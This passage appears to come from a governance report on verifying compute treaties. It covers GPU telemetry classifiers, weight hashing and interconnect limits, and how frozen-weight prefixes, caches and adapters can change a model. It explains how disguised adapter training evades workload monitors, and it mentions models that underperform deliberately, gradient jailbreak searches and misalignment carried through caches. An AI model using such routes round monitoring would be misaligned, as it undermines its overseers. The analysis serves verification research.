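| White-box | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Gradients and fine-tuning |

An update test would catch only fine-tuning, so evaluators with white-box access could still compute gradients. For evaluators, the two tests differ only in how they treat gradients computed on frozen weights.

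The evidence for white-box access doesn't establish how much those gradients contribute by themselves. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Che and colleagues as showing that red-teaming is more effective with access to internals than with queries alone, but "internals" can mean activations, which need no backward pass. Other evidence supports gradients more specifically. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, extra safety training made one model easier to attack with GCG, which uses gradients. Testers also lack a good substitute for gradients when testing systems that read images.

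Deeper access also has drawbacks. An evaluator could leak what it learns or misuse a version of the model without safeguards, and even the probabilities of possible next tokens can reveal details of a model's design. Companies also need staff to manage the access. Charnock and colleagues think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably deal with these problems. For example, evaluators could run white-box tools through an interface without holding the weights. The backward passes would then run on the developer's chips, so the developer, rather than the evaluator, would probably need permission.

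European rules already provide for gradient access. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Appendix 3.4 says that evaluation teams should have adequate access to a model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients and raw outputs, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent outside evaluators, whom developers must appoint unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

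How much this guarantees depends on the word "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so a developer could argue that a given test doesn't need gradients. The definition also allows for best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, and Charnock and colleagues match these to their black-box, grey-box and white-box access levels. On their reading, black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access would suit a model with a large jump in capabilities. They expect these standards to change over time.

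The code also covers work that changes weights. Appendix 3.2 gives fine-tuning as one way to keep a test from underestimating a model, including one that deliberately performs badly. Developers must at least match the methods a relevant attacker could use. Appendix 3.3 lists fine-tuning attacks among the pressures that safeguards may have to withstand. An attacker who steals a model's weights, or downloads an open model, can compute gradients and fine-tune it regardless of any treaty. Testers limited to forward passes could not fully reproduce such an attack.

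The code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission's enforcement powers include requesting access to models. A treaty that counts any gradient computation as training could therefore restrict a regulator's experiments as well as a company's.

Even if governments licensed such work, the licence could arrive too late to be useful. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A two-week wait for a licence would have outlasted those tests. It would also use up half of the 20 business days that the code sets out as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

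## Whether a monitor can tell frozen-weight work from training

Evaluators would not need a licence for every experiment if inspectors could reliably confirm that gradient work had left the weights unchanged. Several monitoring methods already distinguish ordinary training from ordinary inference quite well. But researchers have tested them on jobs that update weights or run only forward passes, while an attribution study runs backward passes without updating weights.

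### Reading a chip's own counters

NVIDIA's chips have counters that continuously track their activity. In their telemetry study of June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these counters once a second. The nine counters measure how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the rest of the computer. They don't reveal weights, training data or code.

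The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They cut the records into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, variation and repeating patterns. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, classified each window as training or not. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, identifying 98.9 per cent of the training windows and mislabelling 3.06 per cent of the others as training. On GPU models missing from its training data, it was over 99 per cent accurate for undisguised work.

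Even with a false-positive rate of 3 per cent, most flags can be wrong. Suppose training makes up 1 per cent of the windows in a data centre. Out of 10,000 windows, the classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 training windows and about 300 of the 9,900 others, so three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. Inspectors could wait for many flags in a row, since a large training run lasts for weeks, but a long attribution study would also run for many windows.

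The 3.06 per cent also comes entirely from inference and non-AI work. The paper describes no job that runs backward passes without ever updating the weights. Gradient accumulation comes close, because it runs several backward passes before each update, but it still updates the weights. "Forward-only execution" is also close, but the researchers removed both the backward pass and the update from a training job. Removing only the update would have produced a frozen-weight job. The classifier has therefore not been tested on saliency maps, attribution patching, training-data attribution or gradient searches for inputs. Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their workloads, so others could add these cases.

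### When a backward pass costs twice a forward pass

Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason why training should stand out. A backward pass takes about twice the FLOP of a forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them. They argue that a developer can spread this energy use over a longer time but can't avoid it without giving up the weight update.

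The argument holds only if the backward pass computes weight gradients. Without them, the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, rather than twice as much.

Research on LoRA, the best-known kind of adapter, supports this, because LoRA training also keeps the original weights frozen. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs (2026)* explains that freezing a layer's weights removes their gradients and the optimizer's running averages, but leaves one multiplication by the weights in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. *DATE-LM* likewise estimates that a backward pass with LoRA takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

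*Go Beyond Your Means* (2025), a paper on making models forget particular training examples, reports that each gradient step on an image model with 86 million parameters took 26.98 trillion FLOP with full training and 17.68 trillion with adapters. The ratio is 1.53, close to the 1.5 expected if adapters skip a third of the arithmetic.

The table compares the total computation in several jobs with the computation in their forward passes alone.

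| Job | Total FLOP ÷ forward-pass FLOP | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot inference | 1 | No |
| GCG search | 1.002 | No |
| Attribution patching | 1.5 | No |
| Saliency map | 2 | No |
| Adapter training | about 2 | Yes, through new weights |
| Training-data attribution | 3 | No |
| Full training | 3 | Yes |

A monitor therefore can't tell from this ratio whether a job is training. Training-data attribution uses as much arithmetic per token as full training but doesn't change the model, while adapter training changes the model and uses about a third less. Recomputing activations to save memory makes the ratio even less reliable, because it raises adapter training to about three times the FLOP of a single forward pass, the same as full training without recomputation.

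An inspector would also need to know how many tokens a job had processed, and none of the nine counters records that. A chip can run near full power for an hour on either kind of work but process fewer tokens when it trains. Rahman and Tajdari cite evidence from Microsoft's data centres that inference draws less power than training. This is probably partly because a chatbot writes one token at a time, which leaves the processor waiting for memory. Attribution usually handles a whole prompt at once, so it would keep the processor busier.

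The version of the classifier meant for practical use first separates AI work from everything else, then separates training from inference. For the second step, Rahman and Tajdari removed the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed and kept only patterns over time, partly so that the results would not depend on a particular chip.

In a separate analysis on one type of chip, they calculated arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a job performs per byte it moves to or from memory. Of 286 non-training configurations, 101 fell within the range for training, so they had good reason to look at patterns over time. The overlap was especially close for language models reading a prompt at 32-bit precision. Computing a saliency map starts with the same kind of forward pass over a whole prompt, so its arithmetic intensity would probably fall in the training range too.

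### Why adapter training looks like attribution

Suppose a researcher computes saliency maps for a set of texts, and a developer trains an adapter on the same texts with the same model. Both jobs send activation gradients back through frozen weights and skip nearly all the weight gradients, so each takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, an adapter 16 numbers wide adds about 1.2 per cent to that computation. A monitor that could measure computation only to within 5 per cent could not tell the two jobs apart by the amount they use.

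The physical differences between them are fairly small. The developer's software needs extra memory to store the inputs to the layers that have adapters, and it updates the adapter's weights. In the example, each update changes about 131,000 numbers per layer, compared with 16.8 million in full training, so the update finishes much sooner.

Of the 20 families of disguised training that Rahman and Tajdari tested, adapter training was the hardest to detect. A regulator could catch more of it by lowering the probability at which the classifier raises an alarm, but this would probably also flag more attribution.

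*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a different kind of classifier, fitted only to power readings from training runs of Llama models. The researchers then measured how far other jobs were from the Llama pattern. Training runs of Qwen models were close to it, while inference and the training of an image classifier were further away. A frozen-weight job repeats the same forward and backward passes as training, so it could also be close to the pattern, unless the weight update is what distinguishes training.

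### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) examined the parts of a training step separately. They clamped a current sensor around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and took about ten million readings a second. An inspector could own such a sensor, whereas an operator who controls the computer could fake the chip's own counters. The researchers made five-second recordings of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and of 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data.

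The weight update distinguished training more clearly than the backward pass did. Forward and backward passes draw a relatively steady current, but the chip draws less during an update because it spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that labels a job as training if the current dips deeply and the dip has the low frequencies typical of an update.

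This is encouraging for an update test, because a frozen-weight job should produce no such dip. But every training recording included at least one complete update, and no inference recording included a backward pass, so the main classifier could have learned to recognise either updates or backward passes. If it relies partly on backward passes, it may label attribution as training.

The same finding is a problem for a gradient-occurrence test. A random check is more likely to catch a backward pass than a weight update, because updates are rarer, but that advantage shrinks if the sensor has trouble telling a backward pass from a forward pass.

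The differences may also fade as AI systems change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifying workloads depends on training and inference having different physical signatures, and that these signatures may become more alike.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, consider a harder case, in which inspectors can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. The inspectors would send the chip timed puzzles. A slow answer suggests that the chip is busy with other work, and a related test checks whether data are in the chip's own memory. The puzzles indicate roughly how busy the chip is, but not whether the work changes any weights.

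### Checking the weights before and after

A monitor could check more directly whether the weights changed by inspecting them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips save the weights in their memory at random times and record a hash of each snapshot. The developer would later have to provide a record of the training run that produced those weights, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check the record. Shavit notes that inspectors could verify the weights used for inference in a similar way. The method should also work for frozen-weight research, because the chips hold the same weights throughout.

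These snapshots would rarely capture a small experiment, though. Shavit's worked example assumes that each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days. At that rate, a job that uses eight chips for an hour has about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in any snapshot. The design makes sense for detecting long training runs across many chips, but a researcher could seldom use it to show that a particular job was harmless.

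To show that the weights did not change, the researcher could commit to a hash of all of them before the job and again afterwards. Nothing writes to frozen weights, so the two hashes should match exactly. Repeated training steps are harder to compare because rounding can make their results differ slightly.

More recent systems keep a verifiable record of the weights throughout a job, mainly to show that someone trained a model as claimed. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a short fingerprint of the weights and the optimizer's running averages before and after every update. The fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next, and the system occasionally repeats an update to check it. With this system, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times as much memory. In a frozen-weight job,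 the fingerprint of the weights would stay the same throughout.

Other systems save complete copies of the weights during the run. In *OVIG* (2026), a provider who trains a model for somebody else commits to saved states, and auditors rerun randomly chosen intervals between them. *SciCheck* (2026) does much the same for scientific work. It takes the distance between the weights at the end of the rerun segment and the recorded weights, and divides it by how far the weights moved during that segment. Frozen weights don't move, so this would mean dividing by zero. A version for frozen-weight work would need to check for an exact match instead.

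These comparisons work only if the hash covers every number the job can tune. In the earlier adapter example, the developer kept w1 at 3 and moved a new weight, a, from 0 to −0.02. A hash of w1 and w2 would be the same before and after, even though the model now gives different outputs. It would also stay the same if the developer tuned the constant c or another learned prompt. Inspectors need to know the program to tell which numbers the job can tune. Shavit points out that even finding the weights is difficult, because different programs store them in different parts of memory.

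Matching hashes also don't show what happened in between. A job could copy the weights, update the copy and send it elsewhere while the original stayed the same. To rule this out, inspectors would need to know what else the chips did and what data left them.

### Limiting the traffic between machines

When a developer trains one model on many machines, each machine computes weight gradients from different data, and the machines have to combine them before updating the weights. Machines that only run a finished model have no gradients to exchange. An interconnect limit uses this difference by capping the data that can pass between machines.

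For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small prototype with two machines and four GPUs. In one comparison, training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the machines, while inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabyte per second for this setup. Image generation came closest to that limit, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second.

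The gap should be large for bigger models too. For a model with 671 billion parameters, a full set of weight gradients takes about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. With an update roughly every ten seconds, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training needs bandwidth on the order of 100 gigabytes per second, compared with about 1 megabyte per second for inference.

Most frozen-weight jobs would stay under the limit because they have no weight gradients to combine, but staying under it is weak evidence that a job isn't training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that the limit may not stop adapter training or reinforcement learning, and it does not prevent small training runs inside a group of connected chips. They also left experimental workloads out of their tests, although experiments account for a significant amount of chip use.

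The limit could even obstruct research that changes no weights. The following figures assume that the data have to cross a single link at 1 megabyte per second:

- Loading a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each would take about 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exceptions for loading models, since inference needs this too, but interpretability researchers may switch models often.
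- Scores for the 2.7 billion components in the Chinchilla example would take about three hours to send. They would also set off the prototype's alarm for sending more than 2 gigabytes in an hour.
- TrackStar's index of compressed gradients, at 96 terabytes, would take about three years.

Researchers could avoid some of this by keeping results on the machine that computed them or by using many links at once. Still, an interconnect limit could delay a large attribution study but not a small adapter-training job.

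### Re-running a sample of the work

Repeating a declared job gives inspectors the most complete evidence about it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an operator could send a full record of a training run to a data centre trusted by both sides. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the run there to verify nearly everything about it, including the data and the model's design.

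For a frozen-weight job, the operator would give inspectors the program, the model, the inputs and the results. The inspectors could read the program to see whether it updates anything, then rerun it to check that it produces the same results. Schemes that permit only inference already use this kind of check, but to allow frozen-weight research they would also have to approve programs that compute gradients.

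Frozen-weight work is well suited to checking by sampling. To repeat a segment from the middle of a training run, inspectors need the weights and the optimizer's running averages from the start of that segment, so the developer has to save many large checkpoints. With frozen weights, one copy of the model is enough for every sample. To check TrackStar's search through 365 million passages, for example, inspectors could recompute the gradients for 300 passages chosen at random, which would take less than a millionth of the original work. If 1 per cent of the saved gradients were false, the inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false gradient.

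Each step of a GCG search starts from the string that the previous step produced, so the steps have to run in order. That string is only 20 tokens long, so saving it after every step takes almost no space. The software picks candidates at random, so the researcher would also need to save the random choices for inspectors to repeat them.

A successful repeat shows what the declared program does, but it doesn't rule out that the chips also did other work. Baker and colleagues would therefore also check that the declared jobs account for all the computing done. Inspectors could estimate that total from sensors such as power meters.

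Frozen-weight research makes compute accounting harder. A saliency job needs about 4 FLOP per parameter for each token, but uses 6 if the programmer forgets to turn off weight gradients. Inspectors who expected 4 could mistake the extra 2 for a hidden job. If they allowed 6 for a job that needed only 4, a third of the allowance could be used for other work. They would have to rerun the program with its original settings to know which figure was right.

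Baker and colleagues list both parts of this approach among unsolved research problems. Inspectors need better ways to predict how much power a declared job should use, and they need tests for code and data designed to make a false declaration pass.

### The experiment that is missing

Gargiulo and Kulp's study would be a good starting point for testing frozen-weight jobs. For each model, they kept the batch size and text length the same and changed only the task. Researchers could add the missing tasks and compare six versions of the same job:

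| Version | Weight gradients | Parameter update |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes only | None | None |
| Activation gradients, frozen weights | None | None |
| All gradients, frozen weights | Computed and discarded | None |
| Adapter training | For the adapter | Adapter only |
| Full training with a step size of zero | Computed | Runs, but changes nothing |
| Full training | Computed | All weights |

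The most important comparison is between adapter training and computing activation gradients with frozen weights, because the two require nearly the same arithmetic. Comparing full training with a run that computes all the gradients but discards them would show how much the weight update contributes to the signal the monitor measures.

In the version with a step size of zero, the software does all the arithmetic of an update but multiplies each change by zero before applying it, so the weights stay the same. The chip's power draw should still be almost the same as in full training. If a classifier labels this version as training, it has detected the arithmetic of an update rather than a change to the model. Only checking the weights could show whether the model had changed.

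Researchers should first run the existing classifiers on the new recordings to measure how often they raise false alarms. They could then retrain the classifiers with frozen-weight examples and test them on models and research methods left out of the retraining. Otherwise a classifier might memorise the pattern of one saliency program and fail on the next.

Gargiulo and Kulp have already published recordings of forward passes, adapter training and full training. Recording each of the three missing versions ten times on each of the 17 models would produce 510 recordings. At five seconds each, they would take less than 45 minutes, plus the time to load the models. If none of the 170 recordings of activation gradients caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate would probably be below about 2 per cent, assuming the recordings were independent. Recordings of the same model are likely to be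 similar, so the result would be less certain.

A test on one chip would not be enough for a treaty about large data centres. Researchers would also have to record groups of connected chips, read their counters at the same time and make longer recordings. If a large run updates its weights every ten seconds, a five-second recording contains a complete update at most half the time, and the other recordings could look just like frozen-weight work. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a planned follow-up to the telemetry study. The follow-up would use six GPUs and sensors for heat, sound, magnetic fields and current, and could include the same six versions.

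If the classifiers could separate frozen-weight work from adapter training, inspectors could skip most attribution studies and re-run only the suspicious jobs. Otherwise, inspectors would have to sample both kinds of work at the same rate, and researchers would need to keep the programs, inputs and results for every job that might be sampled.

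## What an exemption could let through

Matching hashes show that a job did not change the original weights, but a developer can make a model much better at some tasks without changing them. The gains come from numbers stored outside the original weights: learned prompts, trained caches, vectors added to the activations, and adapters. An exemption for any job with frozen weights would cover all of these. How much it would let through depends on whether such numbers can give a model new abilities or only bring out those it already has.

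### Learned prompts and prefixes

A learned prompt, or soft prompt, consists of invented tokens. Each one is a list of numbers as long as an ordinary token's embedding, but it doesn't have to match any word. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) explains that a developer can start from the embeddings of a written prompt and tune the numbers directly. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, twenty invented tokens contain 81,920 numbers.

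Prefix tuning goes further by changing the information that attention uses. In an attention layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. To process a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The software stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) added invented positions at every layer and tuned their keys and values.

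A prefix can fill the cache with keys and values that the frozen model would not compute from any written prompt. Even one invented token at the input gives more control than a real one. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prompted the language model LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens and got 24,426 different completions. By tuning a single invented token, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively.

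### What a prefix cannot change

Petrov and colleagues also proved a limit. Suppose a token gives three-quarters of its attention to one earlier word, whose value is 4, and a quarter to another, whose value is 8. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. Now add a prefix with a value of 9 that takes a fifth of the attention. The two words keep the other four-fifths, still in the ratio of three to one, and the output is 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8. In general,

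new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × v

where a is the prefix's share of the attention and v is its value. The prefix pulls the output towards v, but within that layer it can't make the token pay more attention to the second word than to the first. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, can.

Their experiments with very small models illustrate this. They trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits into ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort them into descending order with 85 per cent accuracy, but using a prefix instead gave zero accuracy. Another model had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), but its input didn't indicate which one to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix raised this to between 90 and 98 per cent for whichever task the researchers chose.

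Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a deeper model that had learned the same four tasks reached 93 per cent accuracy on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, a combination its earlier training had not included. It reached only 1 per cent on counting how often each digit occurred, which needed a new skill. An adapter with exactly as many trainable numbers as the prefix reached 92 per cent on the counting task.

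The limit is weaker in a real model. A prefix in one layer changes the inputs to the next, so it can alter the next layer's attention, though in a more restricted way than fine-tuning can. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that long prefixes change attention patterns considerably but still perform badly, and concludes that fixed attention isn't the reason. Petrov and colleagues warn that they mostly studied toy problems.

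Other theoretical results on what a prompt can make a frozen model do are mixed. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a pair of examples that no learned prompt can make a given one-layer model memorize. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces, and find limits that only tuning the weights can overcome. But *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that a model with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another, given the right prefix. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that even a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate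 a wide class of functions, though this requires long prompts containing large numbers.

These proofs show that a suitable prompt exists, but not that gradients can be used to find one for a real model. Still, a drafter can't rely on theory to guarantee that a model's abilities stay the same when its weights are frozen.

### Caches that hold new knowledge

The clearest evidence of new knowledge comes from training a KV cache on a body of text. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) first tuned a cache to predict a text word for word. The model could then recite the text almost perfectly but answered other questions about it badly. So they had the model write questions and answers about short pieces of the text, and tuned the cache until the model's predictions matched those it made with the relevant piece in its prompt. On average, the new cache worked as well as putting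 the whole text in the prompt and used 38.6 times less memory.

One test was to translate into English from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The researchers trained a cache for an 8-billion-parameter model on a textbook of 484,000 tokens, nearly four times what the model could read at once. With the cache, the model scored 11 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its prompt. Petrov and colleagues had expected prompting to fail at translating into a language the model had never seen. Translating out of one is probably easier, but the result still suggests that a trained cache can add more than their toy models imply.

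Eyuboglu and colleagues compared their caches with adapters, not with full fine-tuning. The caches scored 4.5 points higher on Kalamang than adapters that took up the same memory, about 0.6 gigabytes. As the adapters grew, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 54.7 to 45.3 per cent, while larger caches lowered it only to 54.3.

*Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) trained a separate cache for each document in five collections. The table gives the percentage scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model, on three of those collections.

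| Documents | Question alone | Whole document in the prompt | Cache a tenth as long | Cache a hundredth as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| Stories and articles | 43.6 | 82.5 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Financial reports | 2.9 | 66.8 | 50.7 | 23.0 |

The patients are fictional, so the model can't have learned their records beforehand, though its original training may well have included some of the stories. This study doesn't include a full fine-tuning comparison either, and the cache does worse than the document itself in all three rows.

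Trained caches are less alarming than the word "knowledge" suggests. For most documents, anyone could get a slightly better result by pasting the text into the prompt, which no proposal would count as training. A trained cache mainly adds speed, lower running costs, and the ability to use texts too long for the model to process at once.

### Bringing out reasoning

The results on reasoning look more dramatic and require far fewer stored numbers. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one steering vector to the activations at the end of each layer and tuned the vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the vectors contain about 131,000 numbers in total. The chat version's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 66.0 to 87.2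 per cent, matching full fine-tuning.

In the study, the base version of the same model rose from 1.1 to 70.4 per cent with steering vectors, compared with 76.5 per cent with full fine-tuning. The scoring gives credit only for answers in a particular format, so much of the gain from steering vectors was probably the model learning to present answers it could already work out.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, supports this reading. A single vector trained in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half the gap to full fine-tuning. The vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of every prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

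Even smaller changes can improve a model's scores. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built adapters in which each trained number sets the strength of a fixed random change to the model's weight tables. Every layer can share the same few numbers. With 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91 per cent on GSM8K. The study gives the untrained model's score as 76 per cent in one place and 88.2 in another, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The more informative average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

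Twenty-six bytes hold about as much text as a short phrase, too little to contain the methods for solving these problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for instance towards longer answers. They tested the method only on mathematics, and it worked much less well when the model learned from written solutions instead of by reinforcement learning.

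The table compares the frozen-weight results with full fine-tuning where the same study reports both. Scores are percentages. The first and last scores in the 13-number and 196-number rows come from an earlier study.

| Stored numbers | Task | Before | Original weights frozen | Full fine-tuning | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Sorting downwards, toy model | 0 | 0 | 85 | New skill |
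| Trained cache | Questions about fictional patients | 37.5 | 80.1 | Not tested | New knowledge |
| Steering vectors | GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | Mostly existing ability |
| Steering vectors | Competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 | Mostly existing ability |
| Adapter, 13 numbers | Six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | Mostly existing ability |
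| Adapter, 196 numbers | The same six tests | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | Mostly existing ability |

*ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) compares prefixes, adapters and full models trained on the same worked examples. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a prefix scored 41.92 per cent and beat both alternatives. That test has only 198 questions, so a few lucky answers could move a score by several points. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the prefix left the model at its starting score of about 13 per cent, while training the weights lowered it to about 10.

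Gupta and colleagues also prove that a prefix can do things an adapter can't. This seems to contradict the counting experiment, but they adapted the part of attention that computes keys and values, while Petrov and colleagues adapted the MLP layers. Neither result shows whether prefixes or adapters are more capable in general.

A model can also pick up new habits while its weights stay frozen. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained adapters for 12 behaviours, then let the original model answer using the cache that the adapted model had computed. Conventions such as always replying in German carried over well. One adapted model, trained on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers 7.2 per cent of the time. The original model never did so on its own, but it did 4.8 per cent of the time when using the adapted model's cache. Capabilities such as turning sentences into structured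 records mostly didn't carry over. This doesn't contradict the work on documents, because these caches weren't tuned directly. But a rule concerned only with capability would overlook a change in behaviour that safety researchers care about.

### Why frozen weights are a weak condition

In each of these experiments, the developer could truthfully say that the original weights were frozen. An exemption that requires only this would therefore cover some work whose sole purpose is to change how a model behaves from then on. The exemption also has to address other stored numbers that the developer can reuse.

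"Numbers produced by gradients" would be too narrow a description of these adapters, because some can be made without a backward pass. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tuned the same kind of tiny adapter as Morris and colleagues without one. Their software tries a setting, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next setting. Across ten models and adapters of up to four numbers, this method matched or beat gradient-based reinforcement learning with about 30 per cent of the computation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a second network that reads a document and directly writes an adapter or a short cache for it. Once that network exists, making another adapter takes only forward passes.

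A better condition would use the test of lasting results from the discussion of what counts as a parameter. The exemption would apply only if the weights stay unchanged and the job leaves behind no automatically tuned numbers for use on later inputs, whatever method tuned them. A gradient job that keeps its intermediate results has most of what an update needs, so the exemption should also address what happens to those results.

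This wording has a price, because some research on frozen models consists of tuning such numbers:

- *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses prefixes to find out what a model has learned about language.
- *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) tunes prefixes of 8 or 16 invented tokens to test how stable a model's logical judgments are.
- Petrov and colleagues suggest prefix tuning as a check on a model's skills, since failure to learn a task this way suggests that the model lacks something the task needs. Evaluators could use that to look for hidden dangerous abilities.

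Drafters who want to protect this work could keep the broader exemption and attach conditions to it.

### Safeguards a drafter could attach

A limit on what leaves the job would let researchers take out text, charts and scores, but not files that a model can load. It would keep most caches and adapters inside and hardly affect saliency maps or searches for jailbreak strings. But it would hinder researchers who need to share internal data, such as the prefixes from a probing study, so that others can check the findings. Loos and Eberle moved caches between models, so they would have had to do everything within one job. Red teams would need special permission to take out adversarial images, which are also tuned numbers. Inspectors would have to look at the program as well as the file, because 13 tuned numbers look much like any other short row of results.

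A cap on the size of saved results is easier to check, but the size of a result doesn't reliably indicate its effect. The table assumes two bytes per number for adapters and steering vectors, and four bytes for attribution results.

| Saved result | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Adapter with 13 numbers | 26 bytes |
| Saliency map for a 1,000-token prompt | 4 kilobytes |
| Steering vectors for Llama-3.1-8B | 260 kilobytes |
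| Smallest ordinary adapter for a model of that size | 6 megabytes |
| Trained cache as long as 1,000 tokens, 8-billion-parameter model | 150 megabytes |
| Attribution scores for the 2.7 billion components of Chinchilla | 11 gigabytes |
| TrackStar's index of compressed gradients | 96 terabytes |

A size cap low enough to exclude trained caches would also stop researchers from saving attribution scores, which don't change the model. It would still allow the steering vectors that matched full fine-tuning. The cap would work best against large stores of new knowledge. A patient record of 11,700 tokens, compressed to a cache a hundredth as long, still takes up about 17 megabytes, hundreds of times as much as the text. Nearly all the burden would fall on interpretability research, because a red team's best attack is often a single line of text, which would fit under the cap.

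A compute ceiling has a similar weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one of their caches in about half an hour on eight H100s. At half the chips' peak 8-bit speed, that is roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so about 700 such caches could be trained within the draft agreement's limit of 10²² FLOP. Training tiny adapters takes much less compute. When Kulkarni and colleagues scored each setting on the model's single most likely answer, their method overtook the gradient-based one after about 2,000 answers on average. Generating that many answers with an 8-billion-parameter model, at 1,000 tokens each, would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a tenth of one GCG run.

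A ceiling low enough to stop such adapters would also stop nearly all gradient-based red-teaming of language models. A ceiling of 10²² FLOP would mainly prevent longer training, though it would also stop some corpus-wide attribution and the largest red-teaming campaigns. A developer could still train a prefix or adapter for a 100-billion-parameter model on about 25 billion tokens.

Registration wouldn't prevent anything by itself, but it would give inspectors a record to compare with what they find. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews proposals for cloud companies to identify their customers and keep records for regulators. These suit training, where a few known customers book large clusters for a long time. Ansari points out that inference involves a great many small requests, many of them written by programs. Frozen-weight research is closer to inference, so registering every saliency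 map would be pointless. A treaty could require registration only when a job saves tuned numbers for later use, and the entry could list the model, the program and a hash of the saved file.

Most attribution work would then need no paperwork. Studies of learned prefixes and steering vectors would need some, which could slow red teams on short deadlines. The register shouldn't include working attacks, since a leak would expose vulnerabilities the developer hasn't fixed. The register's main weakness is that it relies on honest declarations, because monitors have trouble recognizing adapter training.

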